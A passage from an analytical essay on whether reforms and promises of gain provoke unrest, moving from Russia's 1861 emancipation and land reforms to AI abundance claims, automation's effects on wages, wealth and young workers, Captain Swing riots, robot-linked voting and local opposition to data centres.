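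Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, measured how peasants reacted to the 1861 emancipation. They used a chronicle of peasant unrest that Soviet historians had compiled from police, court and government archives, and coded 3,615 events in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared the serfs with peasants on land belonging to the state or the royal family, whom the reform did not directly affect. The state peasants had gained more rights about twenty years earlier. A bad harvest or more diligent record-keeping should have raised recorded disturbances among all peasants, but an effect of emancipation should appear only among the serfs.

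| Change in events per province per year, compared with 1851–60 | 1861–62 | 1863–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to work, pay or accept terms: serfs and former serfs | +8.35 | −0.24 |
| Refusals: state and royal peasants | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| Theft and violence: serfs and former serfs | +1.94 | −0.17 |
| Theft and violence: state and royal peasants | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Refusals by former serfs rose by 720% during the two years when landlords were drawing up the charters. More than 80,000 peasants took part in disturbances in the province of Podolia alone, and the army used over 80 regiments to restore order across the empire.

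The increase in recorded unrest among serfs remained large when Finkel and colleagues checked it in several ways. One concern was that officials had simply recorded more unrest in those years, because the Ministry of Internal Affairs reported to the tsar more often between 1858 and 1862. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the archive that held mainly the records of the political police, who had been active throughout. In separate tests, they compared 1861–62 with only the three years before it, counted only disturbances that spread beyond one village, counted only those that met a military response, and left out nine western provinces where a revolt broke out in 1863. The increase was smaller in some of these versions, and it never appeared among the other peasants. Allowing for the price of rye made almost no difference.

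So emancipation very probably caused the unrest, but the comparison can't show which part of emancipation was responsible. Finkel and colleagues therefore examined the causes recorded in the chronicle, which gives one for about 57% of the events. In 1861–62 former serfs caused 387 disturbances that concerned liberation, 350 of them out of dissatisfaction with its terms. Another 30 arose because peasants expected a second, more generous liberation. Many believed that the tsar had meant to give them more and that the nobles had cheated them of it.

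This fits Finkel and Gehlbach's model well, but it isn't a clean example of an expectation gap, because landlords often used the charters to cut pieces off the plots that serfs already farmed, or to move them to worse land. Those peasants gained their freedom but ended up with less land or worse land. Liberation-related unrest was more common in provinces with fertile soil, where landlords had the most to gain from keeping land and peasants from fighting for it. We can't tell from the chronicle which peasants were angry about land they had lost and which about land they had hoped for.

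Unrest fell sharply after 1862, perhaps because the army had suppressed it or because most of the charters were finished. The government also improved its offer in the nine western provinces. According to a 2013 draft of the same study by Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, Polish rebels had promised the peasants there land without payment. The tsar responded by cutting peasants' payments by 20%, enlarging their plots by 18–24%, making the sale of land compulsory and replacing the local arbitrators with Russians from elsewhere. The model implies that these changes should have calmed the peasants, but the published estimates don't show this. After 1862, theft and violence by former serfs were 28% below the pre-reform rate across all provinces, but 57% below it when the nine western provinces are excluded. This is a poor test, however, because a war was under way in the west.

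### Reforms that bought peace

Finkel and Gehlbach extended the argument to other countries in their 2020 book, *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*. The abolition of feudalism in France during the Revolution increased unrest in the countryside. When the Ottoman Empire replaced private tax collectors with direct taxation in the mid-nineteenth century, it often had to rely on the same collectors, and people who stood to benefit rioted. Land reforms in Colombia, in Chile under President Eduardo Frei Montalva and in Peru under President Fernando Belaúnde also encouraged unrest. But peasants who gained land in Bolivia, in Costa Rica and in Peru under General Juan Velasco did not rebel. In Bolivia, a central commission run mostly by supporters of reform guided the process. Finkel and Gehlbach chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so they are weaker evidence than the Russian figures.

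Many economists and political scientists start from the opposite idea, that concessions prevent unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Handing out money would not have been enough, because the rich could have stopped once the danger had passed. The vote gave poorer people lasting influence over taxes and spending, which made the concession credible.

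Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Democratization or Repression* that a small concession can look like weakness and encourage people to demand more, which may force an elite to choose between repression and full democracy. Louis XVI's decrees of 1776 were also inadequate concessions by this standard, since the crown reversed them within months.

The best evidence that concessions can reduce later violence comes from Peru. Albertus (2020), in *Land Reform and Civil Conflict*, combined records of all the land that the military government expropriated between 1969 and 1980 with records of killings in the countryside during the internal conflict of 1980–2000. The government had carried out the reform through regional zones, whose borders did not always follow older administrative boundaries. Albertus could therefore compare nearby places on either side of a border, which were probably similar except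 in how much land the government had expropriated. Places with more land reform had less violence later.

Colombia's government did much less. Albertus and Kaplan studied the country's municipalities from 1988 to 2000 in *Land Reform as a Counterinsurgency Policy* (2013) and found that powerful landholders had blocked most large-scale reform. The remaining reforms were small and scattered. Finkel and Gehlbach count Colombia among the countries where reform encouraged unrest. In *Land Reform and Rural Conflict*, Albertus advises governments that want peace to make reforms large enough to reduce grievances and to support them with credit, infrastructure and farm supplies.

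Land reform in Spain may have increased unrest at first and reduced it within a few years. *Land Reform and Peasant Revolution*, by Domenech and Herreros, tracks rural conflict in Spanish towns month by month from April 1931 to July 1936, just before the Civil War. The people who stood to gain from the reform went on strike more often in its first phase. There is some evidence that strikes became less common where the reform took place, but only in towns that a noble family had once dominated.

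The two theories differ mainly in the kind of government they consider. Acemoglu and Robinson consider rulers who can deliver a concession but might later take it back, while Finkel and Gehlbach consider rulers who may be unable to deliver it. A reform should calm people if it is large, hard to reverse, and carried out by officials who want it to succeed or have to answer for it if it fails. An equally large reform is likely to provoke unrest if the government relies on people who would lose from it to carry it out.

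### Promises of AI abundance

Elon Musk, whose companies build AI systems and humanoid robots, spoke at an AI summit that President Trump hosted at the White House on 29 September 2026. Kanchwala, in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, reports that Musk expected AI to bring "universal high income" and better healthcare. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that Musk expected this healthcare to be better than his own ("SI" stands for superintelligence).

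*马斯克放话：AI不会让大家失业 反而实现全民高收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that Musk had said much the same to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in 2023. He contrasts universal high income with universal basic income, a regular payment that covers only essentials, and predicts that AI and robots will produce enough for everyone to live far above that level. He also said that jobs would change, not disappear, and that demand for human labour would remain strong during the transition.

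Musk was strictly making a forecast, since he spoke of the "most likely" outcome. He also gave no date by which he could be proved wrong. People who base their hopes on a forecast may be disappointed without feeling wronged. But he was speaking at the White House as one of the people who would own the machines, so some listeners may reasonably have heard a promise. If a government adopted the idea as policy, it would certainly be a promise.

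Producing more goods does not by itself give anyone an income. Puri (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* that Musk warned it is uncertain whether the benefits will be shared fairly. Each part of the promise depends on different people, most of whom would have to give something up.

| Promise | Who would have to deliver it | What it could cost them |
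|---|---|---|
| A high income for everyone | Governments, by taxing AI companies or owning part of them, and the companies themselves | Part of the profits |
| Better healthcare for everyone | Hospitals, insurers and medical regulators | Fees, and control over who may treat patients |
| Plenty of work during the transition | Employers | Some of the savings from automation |

Finkel and Gehlbach's model fits some of these promises better than others. Most rich countries already pay pensions to millions of people, so they could send out a regular payment without anything like the Russian landlords' cooperation. Raising the money might require such cooperation from large companies, which can move profits between countries and lobby against new taxes, much as the nobles weakened the emancipation terms before 1861 and then shaped how the charters worked. Promises about jobs and healthcare would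 depend even more on organisations that a government doesn't run.

A country without large AI companies would be in the weakest position. Its citizens would hear the same promises as everyone else, but most of the profits would be abroad, where their own government could not tax them. Citizens could then be disappointed in their government even if it had promised them nothing.

Russian peasants could blame the nobles and still trust the tsar, because the tsar had made the promise and the nobles had failed to keep it. AI executives who promise abundance also own much of what they would have to share, so the public would more easily know whom to blame. It is less clear whether the executives would feel any pressure to share. In the model, the elite gives up land only because rebellion would harm it, and gives up less if rebellion would do less harm. Owners who relied on machines more than on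 workers might have less to fear from a strike.

If companies and governments say little about abundance, they might lower the risk of unrest, but people could also end up with less. In the example of the 100 acres, the smaller promise reduced the chance of rebellion but left the peasants with 18 acres, when a larger promise would have brought them 34. People who want AI companies to share their profits may be better off with a public promise they can hold the companies to, even though breaking it would cause more anger.

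## Who is gaining from AI, and what do people expect from it?

Whether people feel cheated by AI will depend on what they get from it and what they expected. So far the clearest gains have gone to shareholders, and the clearest setbacks to young people seeking their first jobs in occupations whose work AI can partly do. Most Americans never expected to gain much, which is a problem for any theory that disappointed hopes cause unrest.

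### Why automation can enrich owners more than workers

An office that handles insurance claims might earn £1 million a year, pay £600,000 of that in wages and leave £400,000 for its owners. Suppose it then spends £70,000 on software to do tasks for which it used to pay staff £100,000. If revenue stays the same, wages fall from 60% to 50% of revenue. The software supplier gets £70,000 and the office saves £30,000, which could go to the owners, to customers through lower prices, or to the remaining staff. The people who did those tasks lose £100,000, more than three times the saving. They may find other work, but they will be competing with everyone else in their position, which tends to push wages down.

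Cheaper claims handling could also bring in more business, so that the office needs more people for the tasks the software can't do. Whether offices end up needing more or fewer people depends on the case. Early experiments raised hopes that AI would narrow the gaps between workers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, and the least experienced agents improved most. But the study covered one firm and can't show whether the agents will earn more, or whether firms will keep hiring as many beginners.

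Economists have usually studied how automation changes wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) also examines its effect on the return to wealth, or what people earn each year on the shares, businesses and other assets they own.

1. Automation increases the demand for capital, such as machines and software, relative to the demand for labour.
2. Savers will supply more capital in the long run only if they earn a higher return on it.
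3. A higher return makes existing fortunes grow faster, so wealth becomes more concentrated.
4. Part of what automation saves goes on paying that higher return, which leaves less for wages.

Fortunes in the model don't grow for ever, because every household runs a risk each year of losing everything, for example through a failed business or a spendthrift heir. In the simplest version the return to wealth settles at a level given by

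**r − ρ = p × σ × α**

Here r is the return to wealth and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The difference between them determines how fast a fortune grows while it lasts. The yearly chance of losing the fortune is p, and σ measures how much people dislike changes in their spending over time. The last term, α, is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, after allowing for wear and tear. If p is 4%, σ is 2, and automation raises the owners' share from 25% to 35%, the gap between r and ρ widens from 2 percentage points to 2.8, and the effect compounds every year.

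Moll and colleagues fitted a fuller version to the United States, where capital's share of income rose from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. They asked what would follow if automating routine jobs had caused the whole rise.

| Position in the income distribution | Modelled change in income |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | falls by 5–10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | hardly changes |
| Top 1% to 0.5% | rises by about 20% |
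| Top 0.1% | rises by about 55% |

Average wages stagnate in this version. Wages fall 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the wage scale and rise 7% for those near the top. Productivity rises by only about 2%, so there is little new income to offset the losses.

The result depends on the second step. In the standard textbook model, savers respond to any rise in returns by investing more until returns fall back to their original level. All the gains from automation then go to workers, and incomes rise by 10–18% at every level. Moll and colleagues defend their assumption with estimates that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest on safe government bonds has fallen.

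There are good reasons not to read the table as history, and even more reason not to read it as a forecast for AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and firms' power to charge higher prices explain much of the measured rise in capital's share. Moll and colleagues also acknowledge other causes. They compare two settled states of the economy, decades apart, and assume that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%. AI could cut costs by much more, which would leave more to share.

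If the model is roughly right, though, most of the anger it predicts would not come from the Tocqueville paradox. The bottom half of the population suffers a real loss, and the next households up stay where they are while those above them gain. The paradox could apply only to people, such as well-paid professionals, who gain a little and see large shareholders gain far more.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

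Labour economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it for them. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

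Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employers were mostly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

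France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts among people aged 21 to 29. Their figures, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, amount to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations.

| Change since November 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
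|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 (to June 2026) | −11% | +10% |
| France: new permanent contracts, ages 21–29 (to March 2026) | −28% | −7.5% |
| France: permanent contracts ending, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

The French rows count people starting and leaving jobs, not people in work, so the 28% doesn't mean 28% of jobs have disappeared. Young people who already have permanent jobs are keeping them, but there are fewer openings for everyone else. Firms that use AI intensively don't employ noticeably fewer people in total than other firms.

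It is less clear that AI is the reason. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that American vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They attribute the later fall in employment to employers not replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the same research, concede that some differences between exposed and other jobs predate ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, which is hard to explain by a hiring freeze in 2022. AI is probably part of the cause, though nobody has shown how large a part.

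Canada gives more reason for doubt. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. MoneySense reports that a later study by the same agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work, though people in those occupations have been no more likely to lose or leave a job. But it dates the change from 2019, which is again too early for AI to fully explain it.

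A graduate who can't get a first job as a translator or junior analyst has lost the career her teachers and parents led her to count on, even though her income hasn't fallen. Her position is close to that of the Tunisian and Egyptian graduates for whom there were no longer enough government jobs. Her grievance is an expectation gap even if she never expected anything from AI.

### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting by hiring fewer people, not by cutting base pay. Economists at the investment firm Apollo found almost the opposite, according to the Fortune article *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They measured exposure by what people use the AI model Claude for, and matched it to official wage data for 321 occupations. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the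 least exposed, with no significant change in employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers fell behind by 10.7 points, while the highest-paid quarter did not measurably fall behind. Apollo estimated the total wage shortfall at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

A drop in hiring of beginners can't explain the difference, because beginners earn least and hiring fewer of them would raise an occupation's average pay. The two teams used different records and measures of exposure, and only 11 occupations met Apollo's standard for high exposure, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect on its results. The payroll evidence covers far more exposed jobs, so it is the safer guide for now. A third study, by researchers at IESE Business School, gives some support to both sides. Lichtenberg reports that among 138 million workers, starting pay at exposed firms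 fell most for junior staff, and those firms also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff.

Whoever is right about pay, slower wage growth is a much milder grievance than a pay cut, because a worker whose wages rise by 2% when they would otherwise have risen by 4% will probably never know.

### Firms and countries

Large firms are ahead in adopting AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms early that year and found that about two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The share was 64% among the smallest firms and 83% among those with at least 1,000 employees. Of the firms using it, 31% said they had already become more productive. In the United States, according to Marciniak, Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested more in AI grew faster, and that the gains went mainly to firms that were already large.

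Workers differ in their use of AI as much as firms do. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that 37% of employees with a degree had used generative AI in the previous year, compared with 7% of those with no more than a high-school education. Exposure to AI is a confusing guide to who is losing, because the workers with the most work that AI could take over also have the most practice in using it and, as a rule, the most savings. The median American in a highly exposed job earns $97,000, compared with $46,000 in a job with little exposure. Highly exposed workers cluster in cities, and a Brookings researcher found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties were mainly urban places that leaned left in the 2024 election.

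INSEE (2026), France's statistics institute, reports that output from computer programming, measured by value added, has been rising in both the United States and France while employment in the industry has fallen. Unless the remaining programmers are earning much more, labour's share of the industry's income must be shrinking.

Gaps between countries may also be growing. The Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area countries whose firms had invested more in AI were also those whose firms planned to invest more, with a correlation of 0.55. The finding is based on firms' plans for future investment and covers only a fairly rich group of countries.

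Firms' forecasts of how AI will affect jobs differ. In the euro-area survey, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively expected to add more staff. The French firms in the survey by Genre and Parpais expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and slightly fewer jobs, and did not expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, most of the saving will go to the owners and suppliers of the software, or to the remaining staff if they can bargain for it, rather than to customers.

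### People who own shares

The largest measured gains are on paper. Lichtenberg, citing Morgan Stanley research, reports that American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. Directly held shares accounted for half of the increase.

| American households | Value of shares | Yearly income from work | Shares as a multiple of income from work |
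|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of earners | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 6.0 |
| Bottom 40% of earners | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 0.9 |

The top fifth owns 87% of these shares. People over 55 own 79%, so little of the gain goes to the age group whose hiring has suffered. The bottom row overstates what poor people own, because many low earners are retired people with savings and no wages. Federal Reserve estimates that rank households by wealth instead give the bottom half only about 1% of all shares.

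Morgan Stanley's economists calculated that if AI cut a top-earning household's pay by 1%, a 4% rise in the value of its shares would make up for it. If those shares were worth six years' pay, they would gain about a quarter of a year's pay, far more than the household lost. The calculation makes sense if households spend only about 4 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. On the same assumption, the shares of a household in the bottom 40% would have to rise by about 25% to make up for a 1% pay cut.

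AI did not cause all of this. Share prices also reflect interest rates and profits in ordinary businesses, and AI companies' nearly 40% share of the growth in large American firms' earnings in 2026 and 2027 is a projection. Lichtenberg also links AI to American companies' profit margins, which reached 15.2% of the value they produced in the second quarter of 2026, close to a post-war high. The Morgan Stanley report behind that figure attributes the jump in profits to higher prices, not to AI making firms more productive.

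Shareholders have most clearly gained from AI, which also makes them the best candidates for a J-curve. A crash after several years of rising prices would leave many of them richer than in 2023 but far poorer than they had come to expect. INSEE warns that a sharp fall would have a major impact on the American economy, but adds that the International Monetary Fund thinks a bubble is less likely than in the dot-com years. Tocqueville thought fundholders were among the people most eager for reform in 1789, but older Americans with retirement accounts seem more likely to respond to losses by voting than by rioting.

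### Americans expect to lose

In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 17% of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 43% thought it was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, while 24% thought the reverse. In a 2024 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, about three-quarters of Americans also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

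Young Americans are no more hopeful. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, a larger share than for immigration or companies moving work abroad. Lichtenberg cites more recent polls that also show concern. Pew found that 57% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and in a survey by the campaign group Public Citizen, nearly three-quarters wanted the government to act on job losses. French opinion is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French treasury, reports that 62% of French people in a 2025 survey thought AI put jobs at risk.

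People in many countries were already pessimistic when AI arrived. In a 2024 Pew survey of 36 countries, a median of 57% said today's children would be worse off financially than their parents. In the United States, 74% said so.

This is a serious problem for applying the rising-expectations theories to AI in the United States. Davies's J-curve starts with years of growing confidence, and Hirschman's drivers are encouraged when the next lane moves because they expect to move too. People who think others are gaining at their expense have no such hopeful phase and are worried from the start, like the peasants Foster described.

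So fear should produce discontent sooner than disappointed hope would, without the years of patience that Hirschman thought could lull a government into complacency. It may also lead to different demands. In the 1996 Russian survey, pessimists were the keenest to restrict the incomes of the rich. A fearful public may likewise want to restrain AI companies more than it wants a larger share of what they make.

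People who expect little from AI are harder to disappoint. A worker who expected to lose her job by 2028 and instead gets a small pay rise has done better than she expected, though she may still resent how much shareholders gained. If AI brings modest gains to most Americans, their low expectations could make unrest less likely than it would be in a more optimistic country with the same gains.

The surveys also overstate how many people are afraid for themselves. In a separate Pew survey of American workers, published in 2025, 52% were worried about how employers might use AI, but only 32% thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally, and 6% expected more. People often judge the country's prospects to be worse than their own. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs but is confident about his own could still be disappointed if his prospects worsen.

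People who aren't hopeful about AI can still have other hopes that it disappoints. A law student who distrusts chatbots, for example, may feel entitled to the career that a law degree used to bring. None of these polls measured what people felt entitled to.

### Are more hopeful countries at greater risk?

Opinion of AI is much more favorable in parts of Asia. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* includes a 2024 Ipsos poll on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

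| Country | Agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

People in China and Indonesia seem to have hopes for AI high enough that they could be disappointed, and Hirschman's theory seems to fit China better than the United States. Cheung's survey already found signs of the theory's hopeful phase in the Chinese countryside, where decades of fast growth had given people reason to think they might share in others' success.

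The Ipsos table is weak evidence for this, though. The people Ipsos surveys online in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole, so the survey mostly misses the villagers who might feel left behind. People can also like an app without expecting it to raise their income. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the spread of AI made them more excited or more concerned. Americans were among the most worried, with half mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. But no more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country, including India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. Most South Koreans had mixed feelings, rather than the high hopes that a revolution of rising expectations would involve.

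China is the country to watch for the classic pattern, partly because many of its young people are already out of work. The official urban unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. Nobody has shown that AI is responsible, and the payroll studies that might show it cover North America and Europe. If Chinese employers employ fewer beginners, as American and French ones seem to be doing, they would turn away people who had been told that AI was their future.

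## Is AI already causing unrest?

So far AI has produced a large backlash but very little unrest. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, but violence linked to AI has been rare, and the largest protests that autumn were about other things. Machines have caused riots before, and the best-studied case helps explain why this backlash has stayed mostly peaceful.

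### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating the harvested crop to separate the grain from the husks. A worker could thresh five times as much with a horse-powered machine and ten times as much with a water-powered one. From August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen in 45 counties set fires, attacked officials and broke machines, often in the name of an invented leader called Captain Swing. In the second half of that year they attacked 514 threshing machines. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

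Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They counted the recorded machines in each of 9,674 parishes, using official farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers that mentioned a machine, such as notices of farms for sale. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

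That comparison alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing soils. The early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and heavy clay made wheat harder to grow. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest, so people on the lighter soils had not already been more rebellious. The machines very probably caused many of the riots.

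It is harder to say how many riots each threshing machine caused. In a simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots, but the comparison based on soil puts the figure above six. The machine records came from advertisements, which missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If each recorded machine stands for several unrecorded ones, the larger figure attributes to one machine the riots that all of them caused.

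Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. Riots were more common near Elham, the Kent village where they began, which suggests that one village's example encouraged the next. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to the start of a wildfire.

In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest, probably because labourers who lost their winter work could move to a town for another job. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these two results as suggestive, because their soil-based method works poorly when applied to only part of the data.

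The labourers had suffered a real loss, so their riots don't support the Tocqueville paradox, but Britain as a whole was getting richer. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. People were also working about 20% longer, so real hourly pay fell slightly.

AI's effects on work have so far been slower and more scattered than those of threshing machines. The shortfall in young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI built up over more than three years and across the whole country, while a threshing machine could take away a village's main winter work. Farm labourers in 1830 also had few peaceful ways to object, because hardly any of them could vote.

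### Robots and votes

People who lose out to machines today can usually vote, and some seem to have used their votes to object. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured how exposed voters were to automation. A voter's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because automation may already have pushed him out of a better one. So they estimated which jobs a similar person would probably have held before automation, how easily robots could do those jobs, and how quickly robots were spreading in each country and year. By this measure, a man who would once have been a welder counts as exposed even if he now drives a taxi.

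Anelli and colleagues studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right*, the researchers describe automation as only one of several causes. Stanig suspects that voters turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined, which would fit the evidence that organisation shapes how people act on a grievance.

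Frey and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the 2016 American presidential election. They compared 3,108 counties by how quickly local industries had adopted robots since shortly before the 2012 election. Counties at the 75th percentile of adoption swung towards Donald Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than counties at the 25th. The difference shrank to about 0.4 points among counties in the same state with similar populations, industries and exposure to foreign trade. The average swing was 5.9 points, so robots could explain only a small part of it.

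They also estimated that if robot use had hardly grown in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and the presidency. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes in his favour could be said to have decided the election. County-level figures also can't show whether the workers who lost out were the ones who changed their votes.

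If the estimates are right, automation has already produced a backlash in elections. Voters turned against governments and established parties more than against machines, since the radical right did not campaign mainly on robots. A Bocconi University article quotes Colantone as saying that people who lose from automation and those who lose from globalisation vote in similar ways. *Misattributed blame* suggests a reason, arguing that people often misjudge the cause of their economic troubles and end up demanding policies that help them little. It mentions automation among the threats that people mistake for the effects of foreign trade.

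### Experiments with warnings about AI

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three survey experiments to test whether telling people about automation would redirect their anger if they blamed the wrong cause. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants also kept their views on immigration after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

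Newer experiments on AI have also found modest effects. Zhang and Anil Menon gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that early dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for government help such as retraining.

Using generative AI had a different effect from hearing about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use it. Those who did felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy. So people may want more government help without fearing for their own jobs.

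The largest of these experiments tested whether politicians could turn worry about AI into action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among participants who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

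The statements still didn't mobilise people. The share willing to sign a petition fell by about three percentage points among those who read an optimistic or balanced statement. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Those who signed most often chose a petition that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians had good reason to say little about AI.

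They also describe two studies that help explain the weak response. In one, by Anelli and others, workers watched videos of AI doing the task they performed most often. This changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. That suggests people who see the threat to their own work want to restrain the technology more than they want compensation. In the other, by Borwein and others, automation and AI did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers.

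Reading a paragraph in a survey is much milder than what happened to the threshers, and most participants already expected AI to cost jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) instead asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India what they expected for their own industries. The AI company Google DeepMind supported the survey. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think that the political system was "rigged", and this link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status. Some people may be gloomy about both AI and politics, so the survey can't show that the first belief causes the second.

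### Local campaigns against data centres

Battiston and colleagues ran their survey when AI was still a minor political issue. Within two years it had become a major one in hundreds of American towns, because companies wanted to build data centres there.

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects between January and March 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch monitors local opposition and sells detailed reports on it. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states. The total for the second quarter was smaller, according to *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives third-quarter figures from another tracker,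 Relae.

| Period | Projects | Value | What the tracker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | stopped (Relae) |

Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the last row doesn't mean that opposition collapsed in the summer. Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Some of the 16 may still go ahead, since a developer turned away by one town can apply to another.

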